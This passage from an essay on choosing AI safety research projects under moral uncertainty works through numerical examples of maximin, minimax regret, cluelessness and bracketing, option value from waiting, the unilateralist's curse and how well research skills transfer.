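One test, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst score is highest. Another, minimax regret, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between an option's score under a worldview and the best score under that worldview. If "loss of control" is right, the best project scores 60, so choosing the audit would mean a regret of 60 − 2 = 58. A third test is whether a project scores positively under every worldview.

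| Project | Worst score | Regret: loss of control | Regret: present harms | Regret: lost benefits | Largest regret | Positive on every view? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant method | −40 | 100 | 25 | 0 | 100 | No |
| Audit | −2 | 58 | 0 | 32 | 58 | No |
| Interpretability tool | −5 | 0 | 25 | 25 | **25** | No |
| Replication study | **+1** | 59 | 18 | 28 | 59 | **Yes** |

The replication study has the best worst case and is the only project with positive value on every worldview. The interpretability tool has the smallest maximum regret. These results don't depend on the credences, so two people who disagree about how likely each worldview is would get the same answers.

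Maximin ignores credences and compares projects only by their worst scores. The tool's worst score is −5, so the newcomer would still choose the replication study even if the tool scored 6,000 instead of 60 under "loss of control." The replication study passes the third test mostly because it changes so little. Someone who always chose projects this way would rarely do harm but might never do much good.

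Minimax regret accounts for missed opportunities, but the result can depend on projects the newcomer would never choose. Suppose a fifth project scores +60 under "present harms" and −100 under the other two worldviews. Its largest regret is 160, so nobody using this test would pick it. But adding it raises the best score under "present harms" to 60, and so raises the tool's regret there to 65. The audit's largest regret is still 58, so the newcomer would now choose the audit over the tool.

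Maximin and minimax regret also require a common scale, which was a problem for expected choiceworthiness. For example, if a unit under "present harms" were worth more than about 2.3 units in the other columns, the audit would have the smallest maximum regret. The test of signs needs no exchange rate, since a positive number stays positive in any unit. It only requires judging whether the project is better than nothing under each worldview.

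### Splitting a year between two projects

Analysts who find a weakness in a plan usually try to repair the plan before they give it up. The audit fails only under "lost benefits" (−2) and the tool only under "present harms" (−5), and each does well where the other fails. If the newcomer spends half the year on each, the scores are:

- Loss of control: 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 60 = 31
- Present harms: 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × (−5) = 7.5
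- Lost benefits: 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × 5 = 1.5

The combination is positive on every view, although neither project is on its own. Its worst score is 1.5, higher than the replication study's 1. With the original credences, its expected value is 15.4, compared with 23.5 for a year spent entirely on the tool, so the protection lowers expected value by 8.1 units. The largest regret also rises, from 25 to 29.

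Spending three days a week on the tool and two on the audit does better still, with scores of 36.8, 5 and 2.2. The replication study scores 1, 2 and 2, so this split is better under every worldview, whatever the exchange rate between them. The expected value also rises to 17.0. Safety is therefore no longer a reason to prefer the replication study, though the skills it teaches might be.

These sums assume that half the time yields half the effect, but research is often harder to divide than that. The half-and-half plan still scores above zero under "lost benefits" as long as half a year on the tool produces more than a fifth of its full effect, because the plan needs just over one unit from the tool to outweigh the audit's −1. If the half-built tool is useless, only the half audit counts, and the plan scores −1 under "lost benefits".

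Choosing the mixture by its worst case alone would be a mistake. Among mixtures of the original projects, the one with the best worst case is roughly 50% audit, 27% tool and 24% assistant method. It scores about 7.4 under every worldview, so its expected value is also only 7.4, about 16 units less than the tool's. Like the year divided according to credence, it also gives about a quarter of the newcomer's time to the assistant method.

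### How far the credences would have to move

Since the newcomer doubts the credences, a useful question is how different they would have to be to change the decision. A break-even credence is the point at which a project's expected value changes sign, or at which one project overtakes another. Suppose the credence in "present harms" stays at 0.35 and the newcomer moves the rest between the other two worldviews. If *p* is the credence in "lost benefits", the assistant method's expected value is:

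−40 × (0.65 − p) − 5 × 0.35 + 30 × p = 70p − 27.75

This is positive when *p* is above about 0.40. The newcomer started at 0.25, so moving 0.15 from "loss of control" to "lost benefits" would be enough to change the project from negative to positive.

| Project | p = 0.25 | p = 0.40 | p = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant method | −10.25 | 0.25 | **10.75** |
| Audit | 7.3 | 6.7 | 6.1 |
| Interpretability tool | **23.5** | **15.25** | 7.0 |
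| Replication study | 1.6 | 1.75 | 1.9 |

Even if the assistant method does some good, the newcomer may have something better to do. The tool is a better choice than the assistant method until *p* reaches 0.52, when the credence in "loss of control" has dropped to 0.13. A newcomer who can't decide between 0.25 and 0.45 for "lost benefits" can therefore choose the tool without settling the question.

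The scores should be varied too. With the original credences, the assistant method would break even at a score of about −14 under "loss of control", instead of −40. Someone who thinks better assistants speed up dangerous work, but only a third as much as the newcomer assumed, would get a positive total. Two researchers could therefore agree on whether each effect is good or bad and still disagree about whether the project does more good than harm.

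### Simple and complex cluelessness

Break-even credences help when the columns contain the effects that matter most, but some philosophers doubt that anyone can list those effects. Cluelessness means having no adequate grounds to say whether an action's total consequences are good, bad or neutral in expectation. If the newcomer is clueless about a project, a score of +1.5 on three worldviews offers little reassurance, because effects missing from every column might be thousands of times larger.

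James Lenman raised the problem in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman, with no way of knowing that she is a distant ancestor of Adolf Hitler. Nearly everything we do may change who is born, since a small delay can affect when a child is conceived. Each different person then goes on to affect others, so the consequences we can foresee may be a tiny part of the total.

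Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that many such cases are harmless. Suppose the newcomer stays ten minutes late to finish the audit, and this changes who catches which train and eventually which children are born. One of those children might become a tyrant, but leaving on time might just as easily have led to a tyrant's birth, and we have no evidence favouring either outcome. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and thinks we can reasonably treat such effects as cancelling out.

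She finds complex cluelessness harder to dismiss. In these cases we have specific reasons to expect large effects in both directions, but no good way to weigh them. The interpretability tool could help developers catch a deceptive model, but it could also make companies confident enough to release more powerful models sooner. The evidence for each mechanism is different, so the newcomer can't treat the two effects as symmetrical, as they were in the example of the two trains.

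### Credences without exact numbers

Andreas Mogensen applied the problem of cluelessness to charity in a 2021 paper. In his example, a donor is choosing between the Against Malaria Foundation, which provides bed nets, and the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to critically ill children. The nets seem far better, but saving lives may increase the population. That could speed up economic growth or deplete resources, and such effects could outweigh the lives saved.

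*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) turns this into a small model. The nets are worth 10 units to a child who would otherwise die of malaria, and the wish is worth 1 unit to a sick child. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor funds the wish, but could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8 if the donor funds the nets.

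- Wish: 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6
- Nets, if the probability is 0.3: 10 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 15
- Nets, if the probability is 0.8: 10 + 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × 50 = −60

The range from 0.3 to 0.8 is an imprecise credence, a set of probabilities someone holds because the evidence doesn't favour any one of them. This differs from being unsure which number is correct, because there may be no correct number. Kollin and colleagues count one option as better than another only if it is at least as good on every probability in the set and better on at least one. A rule called maximality permits any option unless another available option is better in this sense. Neither charity is better than the other, so the donor may choose either.

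Imprecise credences can still rule out some projects. Suppose the newcomer's credence in "lost benefits" ranges from 0.25 to 0.55, and their credence in "present harms" is still 0.35. The tool beats the audit and the replication study throughout that range, so the newcomer can rule out both. The tool and the assistant method remain, because each is better than the other in part of the range. The tool's expected value is never below 7, so it does good in expectation, but the newcomer can't say whether the assistant method does good or harm.

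### The argument from unawareness

Anthony DiGiovanni, one of Kollin's co-authors, thinks the range should be much wider for anyone who cares impartially about everyone the action affects, now and in the distant future. DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that the difficulty goes beyond ordinary uncertainty, because there are many possible futures we can't conceive of and others we think of only in outline. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers an enormous variety of worlds, some of which might be far worse than others.

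DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is vague enough, we have no reason to expect this.
3. Our understanding of the total consequences is that vague for any pair of actions.

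It follows that impartial concern gives us no justified preference between any two actions. The third premise is the boldest. DiGiovanni supports it partly by noting that people who have tried to improve the long-term future have repeatedly discovered considerations that reversed their view of what helps, and probably have not found them all. The possibilities people think of may also be a biased sample, because people notice ideas they find interesting.

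DiGiovanni thinks everyday choices are different. A doctor who prescribes a familiar drug either understands how it works or has evidence that it has worked in similar cases, which justifies a judgement about the patient. Nobody has comparable experience of superintelligence or of civilisations spread across space. But saving a patient also changes the future population, so a doctor who cares about the whole future is as unsure as everyone else whether the treatment does good overall.

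DiGiovanni does not conclude that nothing matters, because other reasons, such as honesty or compassion, still apply. A newcomer who accepted the argument could still refuse to mislead users, keep a promise to a supervisor, or help people whom a faulty system is hurting. But they couldn't justify the interpretability tool by saying that it makes the world's whole future better in expectation.

The argument also applies to robust decision making, because analysts can test a plan only against futures that they or their model can generate. A plan that succeeds in 10,000 simulations is robust to the assumptions the analysts varied, but it may still fail for a reason nobody put into the model. Lempert and colleagues prefer adaptive plans, which is a sensible response because people can change course when they discover such a reason. It doesn't answer DiGiovanni, though, who would ask whether the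 effects of adapting are any easier to foresee.

### Bracketing

Many people feel that the donor should fund the bed nets anyway, because the nets clearly help someone and nobody knows what the effects on future generations will be. Kollin and colleagues try to turn this intuition into a rule, which they call bracketing. The rule sets aside the consequences the donor is clueless about and compares what is left. The donor would therefore ignore future generations, compare 10 units with 1, and choose the nets.

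The newcomer could use it in a similar way. Suppose the audit is 25 units better than the tool for people affected by AI today. For later generations, the tool could be between 200 units worse and 300 units better than the audit. Across both groups, the tool is then between 225 units worse and 275 units better, so the total doesn't show which project is better. If the newcomer brackets out the later generations, the audit is better by 25 units.

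Bracketing sets aside beneficiaries, or regions of space and time, while the table's columns represent worldviews, so bracketing doesn't mean deleting the "loss of control" column. Loss of control could kill people alive now, and a newcomer with good grounds for thinking the tool would reduce that risk should still count those people.

How to set effects aside turns out to be a delicate matter. In bottom-up bracketing, the chooser considers each beneficiary separately, leaves out everyone for whom it is unclear which option is better, and adds up the rest. Kollin and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example in which nobody has any idea whether an event will happen:

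| | Event happens: persons 1, 2, 3 | Event doesn't happen: persons 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1, 10, 0 | 1, 0, 10 |
| Option B | 0, 0, 20 | 0, 20, 0 |

Option B produces 20 units whatever happens and option A only 11. But nobody can say which option is better for person 2 or for person 3, because that depends on the event, so bottom-up bracketing leaves them both out. Only person 1 remains, and option A is better for person 1, so bracketing ranks A higher even though its total is certain to be lower.

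Kollin and colleagues prefer top-down bracketing, where the chooser looks for the largest groups with a clear comparison between the options. Here the comparison is clear for all three people together, so the chooser picks option B. In the charity example, the largest such group is the two children, so the donor still buys the nets. If several groups are equally eligible but favor different options, the rule may give no answer.

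The prize-winning essay Impartial Partially (2026), in *Bottom-Up Bracketing*, defends the version that Kollin and colleagues reject. It argues that altruistic reasons come from particular people, so a total made up of people with no clear complaint of their own shouldn't outweigh one person's clear complaint. This has some appeal, but the newcomer would have to accept 11 units instead of a certain 20.

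Both versions can also produce circular preferences, with A ranked above B, B above C, and C above A, because the chooser sets aside different people in different comparisons. Someone with such preferences might make a series of trades and end up with a worse version of what they started with. Kollin and colleagues avoid this by having the chooser evaluate whole plans. The chooser first rules out any plan that would involve choosing an option that is clearly worse overall, then uses bracketing only on the plans that remain. They aren't confident that this is the best fix, and they suspect it may sometimes fail to recommend gathering useful information.

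They conclude that bracketing favours work with near-term benefits over work motivated by longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future matter most. Bracketing would therefore often favour the audit over the tool. DiGiovanni worries that the grouping of effects may be arbitrary. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) included an essay alongside the outcome of a competition for critiques of the unawareness argument. In comments on that essay, DiGiovanni also doubted that the best-motivated versions of bracketing would give much guidance. Bed nets seem good for some future people and bad for others, so leaving out only the unclear cases may still leave a comparison that nobody can make.

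### Best guesses and slight advantages

One reply is that people should have precise credences. In the online discussion *Andreas Mogensen's "Maximal Cluelessness"*, Halstead argued in 2019 that even someone with a very wide range of possible probabilities would have an average estimate, which would differ from one problem to another. He also pointed out that similar arguments seem to apply to self-interested choices, yet they would not lead him to walk blindly into the road outside his hotel. DiGiovanni could reply that people understand traffic well. But that reply is weaker for choices such as which country to live in for the next 40 years, because people make them without knowing most of the consequences.

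A common argument for precision is that people without it can make a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Suppose the newcomer has a well-funded offer to build the tool and can't say whether the audit is better or worse. They swap the tool for the audit, then swap the audit for a version of the tool with slightly less funding, because they can't rank those two either. They end up with something clearly worse than what they had. Kollin and colleagues answer that a sensible planner would look at the whole series and reject a plan that ends with the worse tool when the better one was available. The newcomer could do this without having an exact number for anything, but would have to remember what they gave up.

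Greaves and William MacAskill also defend longtermism by doubting that any reasonable set of probabilities is wide enough to defeat it. For example, they don't think a reasonable set would include even one probability on which work to reduce AI risk saves as few as 0.001 lives per $100. Kollin and colleagues consider this overconfident, because efforts to prevent disasters can backfire. Research on dangerous pathogens may help someone build a weapon, and publicity about a catastrophic risk may draw it to the attention of people who want to cause a catastrophe. The two sides disagree about whether such harm is likely enough to cancel the benefits, and these examples don't settle that because they show only that harm is possible.

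Another response is to set aside the effects we can't foresee. If newcomers don't know whether a project's unknown effects are good or bad, perhaps they should expect them to cancel out and decide on the known effects. This extends Greaves's treatment of simple cluelessness to all unknown effects. DiGiovanni objects that not knowing whether these effects are good or bad overall is no reason to assume they balance exactly. Discovering one new effect should often change what people expect of the effects they haven't discovered, and then they can no longer assume balance. Robi Rahman replies that if new information shows which way our estimates are wrong, we should correct them and act. DiGiovanni answers that the information supports corrections in several directions, and that it is unclear what the overall correction should be.

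A newcomer could also accept that the evidence is poor and act on a slight advantage. Magnus Vinding's essay *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* criticises maximality because a single dissenting probability can overturn the verdict of all the others. Vinding suggests treating "better" as a matter of degree. One of the formulas he considers divides the distance between the midpoints of two options' ranges by the sum of their half-widths:

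(midpoint of A − midpoint of B) ÷ (half-width of A + half-width of B)

When the credence in "lost benefits" runs from 0.25 to 0.55, the tool's expected value runs from 7 to 23.5, with a midpoint of 15.25. The assistant method's expected value runs from −10.25 to 10.75, with a midpoint of 0.25. The formula gives 15 ÷ 18.75 = 0.8 in the tool's favour. Maximality permits either project, while this formula gives the newcomer a fairly strong reason to choose the tool. But the formula won't always match common sense. With Kollin and colleagues' numbers, the bed nets' midpoint is −22.5, so by this formula the donor should grant the wish.

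Clifton objects that irrelevant facts can change the result of formulas like this. Adding the same background consequences to both options can reverse their ranking, because it may change which probabilities set the ends of each range. Vinding accepts this possibility and thinks it may be less bad than letting one extreme probability determine the choice. DiGiovanni raises a more basic worry, that the ends of the ranges are too vague to give a midpoint. If the newcomer can't say whether the range stops at 0.55 or 0.75, the formula is less precise than it looks. Vinding answers that an option with clearly stronger arguments still has an advantage, even if the size of that advantage is vague.

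*Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, another reply from August 2026, distinguishes hard questions from ones nobody can answer. A newcomer may not know today whether the tool will do more good than harm. To call themselves clueless in DiGiovanni's sense, they would also have to believe that no careful investigation could realistically give them a reasonable expectation about this. That is a strong claim to make before investigating, and DiGiovanni accepts that far more evidence and better concepts might one day help with some choices.

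The competition attracted 76 essays. Its judges, Mogensen, Clifton and DiGiovanni, had all argued that some form of the problem is real, and Aldred and Tremlett report that none of the entries significantly changed the judges' minds. Elliott Thornley won first prize with an argument that brings back the idea of combining projects. Suppose one project does 100 units of good if a certain theory about AI deception is true and none if it is false, a second does the reverse, and a third does 1 unit either way. A newcomer who has no idea whether the theory is true can't show that either of the first two projects is better than the third. But tossing a coin to choose between the first two has an expected value of 50 units whatever the probability of the theory, which is more than the third project's 1 unit.

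Thornley concludes that we should avoid options that aren't best on any reasonable assignment of probabilities, and that we may choose an option that is uniquely best on at least one. This would rule out many cautious projects. Clifton replied that being best on one assignment is weak support, because the same option may look terrible on another. He gave the example of working for a relatively responsible AI company, which might be best on one set of assumptions, while another favours leaving to campaign for a pause in AI development. Clifton thinks such weak support shouldn't override other plausible moral views.

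### Whether worldview diversification applies to one person

Some funders respond to deep disagreement by supporting work that different worldviews recommend. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) explains its version of this policy in *Worldview Diversification*. The funder doubts that all moral frameworks fit on a single scale, so it generally divides money among worldviews according to how credible it finds each one. It accepts that this will not maximise its impact by any single standard.

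Part of the case for diversifying across worldviews is practical. According to Good Ventures' *Worldview Diversification*, giving ten times as much money to one area might do only twice as much good. Holden Karnofsky, who set out the policy in 2016, imagined ten worldviews, one of them five times as good as each of the others. In that case, one grant might do 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 under each of the others. If ten times the money does twice the good, putting all ten grants into the best worldview does 10 units of good. Giving one grant to each worldview does 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, so the funder does better by diversifying even if it knows which worldview is best.

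The same calculation gives a different result for one researcher. One person's work is usually too small a part of a field to use up its best opportunities, so spending ten years on the best worldview's projects might do close to 50 units of good, while spreading those years across worldviews would still do 14. Specialising may also bring increasing returns, because a researcher's fifth year on a topic is often more productive than the first.

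*Rethinking the Value of Working on AI Safety*, an essay aimed especially at people early in their careers, nevertheless recommends that individuals diversify, either by earning money to donate to several causes or by doing work that helps many causes at once, such as research on priorities. It also allows specialising in AI safety as one part of a wider community's efforts. A commenter objected that diversification suits a large funder but makes little sense for an individual trying to maximise expected impact. Another replied that the essay is about uncertainty over which moral framework to use at all, which diminishing returns don't resolve. This is fair, but someone with that uncertainty still needs a reason to divide their own time when other people could work on the other causes.

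A third commenter pointed out that AI safety work can have a share of the portfolio if the author thinks it is slightly good in expectation, but if the author is clueless about it, there is no more reason to include it than to include its opposite. Diversifying can protect a person against backing the wrong worldview, but if they can't tell whether each project does more good than harm, they can't tell whether the combination does either. The half-and-half plan worked because the newcomer had a score for every project under every worldview.

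Karnofsky's argument was also meant for unusually powerful donors. He imagined people with different values agreeing on rules behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows which position they will hold. They would probably want "anyone who ends up with outsized resources" to share them among worldviews. A newcomer with one year of working time has no such power, and many other researchers could serve the people who lost out under the newcomer's choice.

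A newcomer can still use the idea by looking at what others are working on. If dozens of groups are already building tools to detect deception, one more may add little, so the tool's score under "loss of control" should fall. If it falls far enough that the audit scores higher overall, the newcomer could spend the whole year on the audit. The community's work would then be more diverse than if everyone had split their time in the same way.

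## Reversibility, waiting and the option value of skills

So far, the newcomer has treated the choice of project as a single decision, but they will choose again next year and may know more by then. Option value is the extra worth of a choice that leaves later choices open, since one may learn something before making them. People starting out often hear that they should keep their options open. The replication study looks like a good way to do so, because it teaches widely useful skills and doesn't commit the newcomer to any worldview. Economists have worked out when this kind of waiting is worthwhile.

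### Quasi-option value and real options

In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher asked how to decide whether to develop land when the development is irreversible and people may later learn what the wilderness was worth. Claude Henry published on the same problem that year. Quasi-option value is the extra value that preservation has because people can learn before they decide.

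The following example is adapted from the OECD's *Quasi-option value*. A government can clear a forest for farming now, which is worth 200 units, or wait and then decide. While it waits, it will learn whether the forest's species are very valuable, which has a 50% chance of being true. Keeping the forest permanently is worth 320 units if they are and 60 if they aren't. Waiting and then clearing it is worth 140.

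- Clear it now: 200
- Commit now to keeping it permanently: 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 60 = 190
- Wait, then choose: 0.5 × 320 + 0.5 × 140 = 230

A conventional cost-benefit analysis compares only the first two options and recommends clearing the forest. Waiting is better than either, because the government can still clear the forest later if it turns out to be worth little. Waiting would be pointless if the government expected to learn nothing, because it would face the same choice later and could get at most 190.

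Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment in 1994, in what people now call real options theory. A company that builds a factory gives up the chance to wait for news about demand, and Dixit and Pindyck count that lost chance as part of the factory's cost. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes their option value from quasi-option value. Quasi-option value is what learning adds if the forest is preserved (230 − 190 = 40 units), while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net advantage of preserving it (230 − 200 = 30 units).

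Estimates of how much option value matters in practice vary widely. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, respondents valued the chance to learn more for a year before committing at over 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up.

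### When a year of waiting pays

Suppose the newcomer spends a year on the replication study and then finds out which worldview is true. From then on, they work on that worldview's best project, which is the interpretability tool (60), the audit (20) or the assistant method (30). Before they find out, the expected value of those later years is:

0.40 × 60 + 0.35 × 20 + 0.25 × 30 = 38.5 units a year

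Someone who never finds out does best to work on the tool, for 23.5 units a year, so knowing the true worldview is worth 15 units a year. The year on the replication study produces 1.6 units instead of 23.5, so it costs 21.9. Let *q* be the chance of learning the answer during that year and *n* the number of working years left afterwards. Waiting is better than committing permanently to the tool if:

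15 × q × n > 21.9, or q × n > 1.46

If the newcomer is certain to learn the answer, waiting is worthwhile even with only a year and a half left. If the chance of learning it is 10%, waiting is worthwhile only with more than 14.6 years left, and if it is 5%, only with more than 29. The lower chances seem more realistic, since months of organised debate barely changed experts' minds and no observation can settle the values in a worldview.

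Most news is also less useful than a definite answer. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, shows that Arrow and Fisher's option value can't exceed the value of the information in the decision as a whole. News that wouldn't change the newcomer's choice has no value for this purpose. For example, if the news only raised the credence in "lost benefits" from 0.25 to 0.45, the tool would still be the best project, so the newcomer would gain nothing by waiting for it.

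### Starting now and switching later

Few people commit to a research topic permanently. Suppose the newcomer starts on the tool and can switch later, but their skills then fit the new project less well and they lose 30% of its value. The audit would be worth 14 units a year to them instead of 20, and the assistant method 21 instead of 30. If they are certain to learn the true worldview after a year, the later years are worth:

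0.40 × 60 + 0.35 × 14 + 0.25 × 21 = 34.15 units a year

The newcomer who spent the first year on the replication study gets 38.5 units a year, because they can move into any of the projects without a loss. This is only 4.35 units a year more than they would get otherwise, and gaining it meant giving up 21.9 units. Waiting is therefore better only if more than about five years remain (21.9 ÷ 4.35 = 5.03), even though learning is certain. The table shows how the answer changes with the loss from switching and the chance of learning.

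| Loss from switching | Years needed if learning is certain | If the chance is 25% | If the chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Waiting never wins | Waiting never wins | Waiting never wins |
| 10% | 15.1 | 60.4 | 151 |
| 30% | 5.0 | 20.1 | 50.3 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 12.1 | 30.2 |
| Switching is impossible | 1.5 | 5.8 | 14.6 |

These figures are based on the assumption that the newcomer would learn as much about the worldviews from building the tool as from the replication study. They might learn more from the tool, because they would see whether developers use it and what for. If a year on the tool were about 1.4 times as likely to reveal the answer as a year on the replication study, waiting would never be the better choice at a 30% switching loss, however many years remained. If only the replication study could reveal it, perhaps because it exposed the newcomer to several fields, the threshold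 would return to 1.46.

In this example, option value comes from learning and from being able to switch projects easily, and delay alone adds none. A newcomer who wants to keep options open could therefore start on the best project now, write down what evidence would make them leave it, and set a date to check for it. They could also choose methods and collaborators that would be useful for both that project and the audit.

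### What a researcher can and can't undo

A newcomer can leave a job or drop a topic, which stops further harm but doesn't repair harm the work has already done. But the inventor of a published method can't take it back once other people have copied it.

Suppose the newcomer has already developed the assistant method and is deciding whether to publish it. They now have credences of 0.20 in "loss of control", 0.35 in "present harms" and 0.45 in "lost benefits". With these credences, publishing now is worth 3.75 units a year, or 37.5 units in total if the method affects the world for ten years.

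Alternatively, they could hold the method back for a year. If they learn the true worldview in that time, they publish only if it is "lost benefits", which is worth 0.45 × 30 × 9 = 121.5 over the remaining nine years. If they learn nothing, they publish anyway, for 3.75 × 9 = 33.75. Holding back is better if:

q × 121.5 + (1 − q) × 33.75 > 37.5

Delaying publication is worthwhile whenever the chance of learning is above about 4.3%. A chance that small would not justify delaying a career, but a year's delay in publishing loses only 3.75 units in this example and can prevent a large, irreversible loss. The newcomer can also work on something else in the meantime. The calculation leaves out the risk that a rival publishes first, which would reduce the benefit of waiting and could deprive the newcomer of a first paper.

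Irreversibility comes in degrees. The OECD notes that a forest can grow back after farming, though with different ecological features. A researcher can also release work in degrees, by describing a result without sharing the code, or by giving the method only to vetted hospitals and laboratories. Someone who starts with the most limited release can widen it later, but can't narrow it afterwards.

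Waiting can do irreversible harm too. In the OECD's discussion of climate policy, delay allows irreversible warming, although acting early may waste money that can't be recovered. Under "loss of control", a tool for detecting deception may be useless if companies already depend on deceptive models when it arrives. If the newcomer had only two useful years left after the first, waiting would be better than committing permanently to the tool only if the chance of learning were above 73%.

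In an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in May 2026, co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios. AI might automate AI research within a couple of years, in the early 2030s, or only after a plateau that could last decades. In his view, the longer people have, the more they should explore and build career capital, meaning skills, contacts and reputation. Someone who acts as if time is short and turns out to be wrong probably hasn't given up many options.

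Todd nevertheless thinks younger people should generally plan for somewhat later scenarios, because they can do so little in the earliest one. He guesses that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. If growth like that were typical, it would matter far more than anything in the calculations above. But the person in his example gained influence by doing the job for ten years, so the example supports starting work at least as much as waiting.

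### The unilateralist's curse

Publication raises a further problem when several people could release the same method. Suppose a release would be harmful, and each of ten people independently has a 20% chance of misjudging it as good. The chance that at least one of them releases it is:

1 − (1 − 0.20)^10 = 0.89

Even if all ten are careful and well-meaning, and each is right 80% of the time, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them goes ahead with the release. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. In 1859, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one landowner who thought a few would do little harm.

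A majority vote would almost remove the problem if the ten judged independently. At least six would have to make the same mistake, and the chance of that is about 0.6%. If all ten had learned from the same teacher and always agreed, the chance of a harmful release would be 20% with or without a vote.

When a vote isn't practical, Bostrom and colleagues suggest imagining one and acting only if you think the majority would approve. People can also share their reasoning, though this is awkward when the information itself is dangerous. Another remedy is to consider what it would mean if you were the most optimistic person in the group, and to require stronger evidence before acting. In one of their models, someone who is the only person able to act should go ahead if they estimate the value of acting to be above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 when two people could act, and to 1, the typical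 size of an error in the model, when four could.

Suppose the newcomer starts out undecided about the assistant method and then judges that publishing it would do good. If such judgements are right 80% of the time, the newcomer should be 80% confident. The newcomer then learns that an equally reliable researcher had the same method and held it back as too harmful. Their confidence should fall to 50%, and a second such researcher should lower it to 20%. The fact that others haven't published is evidence only if they considered publishing and decided against it, so it helps to ask them.

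One person's restraint alone achieves little. If the newcomer keeps quiet and the other nine decide as before, the chance of release falls only from 89% to 87%. The remedies therefore work best as shared rules. Bostrom and colleagues cite the American microbiologists who paused recombinant DNA research in 1974 until participants at the Asilomar conference agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that history doesn't support this much caution, and quotes the 2016 paper's concession of this. Much of what people now regard as progress came from individuals whose contemporaries disapproved. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, would probably have lost a vote among the people with access to them. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that the curse may once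 have offset excessive deference to authority. They suggest that deference is weaker now that science rewards people for being original and first.

The historical argument is stronger against permanent silence than against consulting people before publication. Asking three knowledgeable critics might delay a paper by a few weeks, and the newcomer can still overrule them. The curse can also work in reverse: if any one of ten people can block a good project, it will be stopped if just one of them misjudges it as harmful. A newcomer should therefore be equally careful about using a veto.

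### General and specialised skills

How much a person loses by switching depends largely on what kind of skills they have. Becker (1994), in *Investment in Human Capital*, distinguishes general training, which makes someone more productive at many employers, from specific training, which helps mainly at the employer that provides it. A machinist trained in the army can work for a steel or aircraft company, while much of an astronaut's training is useless elsewhere. In AI research, statistics and experimental design are fairly general, and knowledge of one company's internal software is specific.

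In a competitive market, trainees pay for general training by accepting lower wages, because an employer that paid for it could lose them to a competitor. Employers tend to share the cost of specific training, since they lose part of their investment if the worker leaves. Becker calls capital invested in specific training "very illiquid". A newcomer should be wary of taking years to learn a skill that only one employer wants unless that employer offers something in return.

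Lazear (2003), in *Firm-Specific Human Capital*, doubts that purely specific skills matter much. He suggests that nearly all skills are general but that employers need them in different proportions. He gives the example of a start-up whose managers had to know about tax law, economics and the programming language Java. Many companies use each of these, but hardly any use all three in the same mixture. With two skills, A and B, a person's productivity is:

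λ × A + (1 − λ) × B

where λ is the weight the job gives to skill A. Suppose A is skill at analysing models, B is skill at investigating how a system affects people, and a specialist has 12 units of A and 2 of B. The tool gives A a weight of 0.8, so the specialist's productivity is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 2 = 10. The audit gives the skills equal weight, so there it is only 7, a loss of 30%.

A generalist with 8 units of each skill has a productivity of 8 on either project. The specialist does better on average unless the chance of having to move is more than two-thirds. Lazear similarly finds that people should specialise more when they expect to stay, and that they then lose more if they have to leave. Specialising is less risky in a market with many employers, because people who leave are more likely to find one that wants a similar mixture of skills, and so lose less.

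The 30% figure is invented. Publication records show that researchers are at a disadvantage when they move far from their earlier work, but the size of the disadvantage varies with the distance.

Skills can be worth acquiring even if the newcomer never changes direction. To make up for the 21.9 units lost, a year of training must add the equivalent of about 93% of a year's work on the tool (21.9 ÷ 23.5) over the rest of the newcomer's career. Doing 10% better work for ten years would be just enough. But the improvement has to be measured against someone who spent the first year building the tool, who will also have learned a good deal.

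The project someone learns a skill on also has its own effects. 80,000 Hours' *How to get good at something useful*, a chapter of its revised career guide, lists machine learning research among the most valuable specialist skills. But it warns that work on frontier AI may speed up progress without helping society adapt, and recommends using the skill to work on safety or to apply existing AI to social problems. With the original credences, a year of learning on the assistant method would do about 10 units of harm.

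### Which research skills keep their value

A skill is worth less if AI can soon do the same work more cheaply. 80,000 Hours says it told many people to learn to code ten years ago, which worked out well for those who did, but that the case for doing so now is much less clear. It currently recommends skills that are valuable today and meet at least two of four conditions:

- they are hard to automate
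- people need them to develop or deploy AI
- they produce things people would want far more of if they were cheaper
- they are hard for other people to learn quickly

Research taste, the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing, seems to meet the first two. 80,000 Hours expects it to become more valuable because someone has to decide which problems AI should work on, and because it takes a long time to find out whether a judgement was good, which makes good judgement harder to train into a model.

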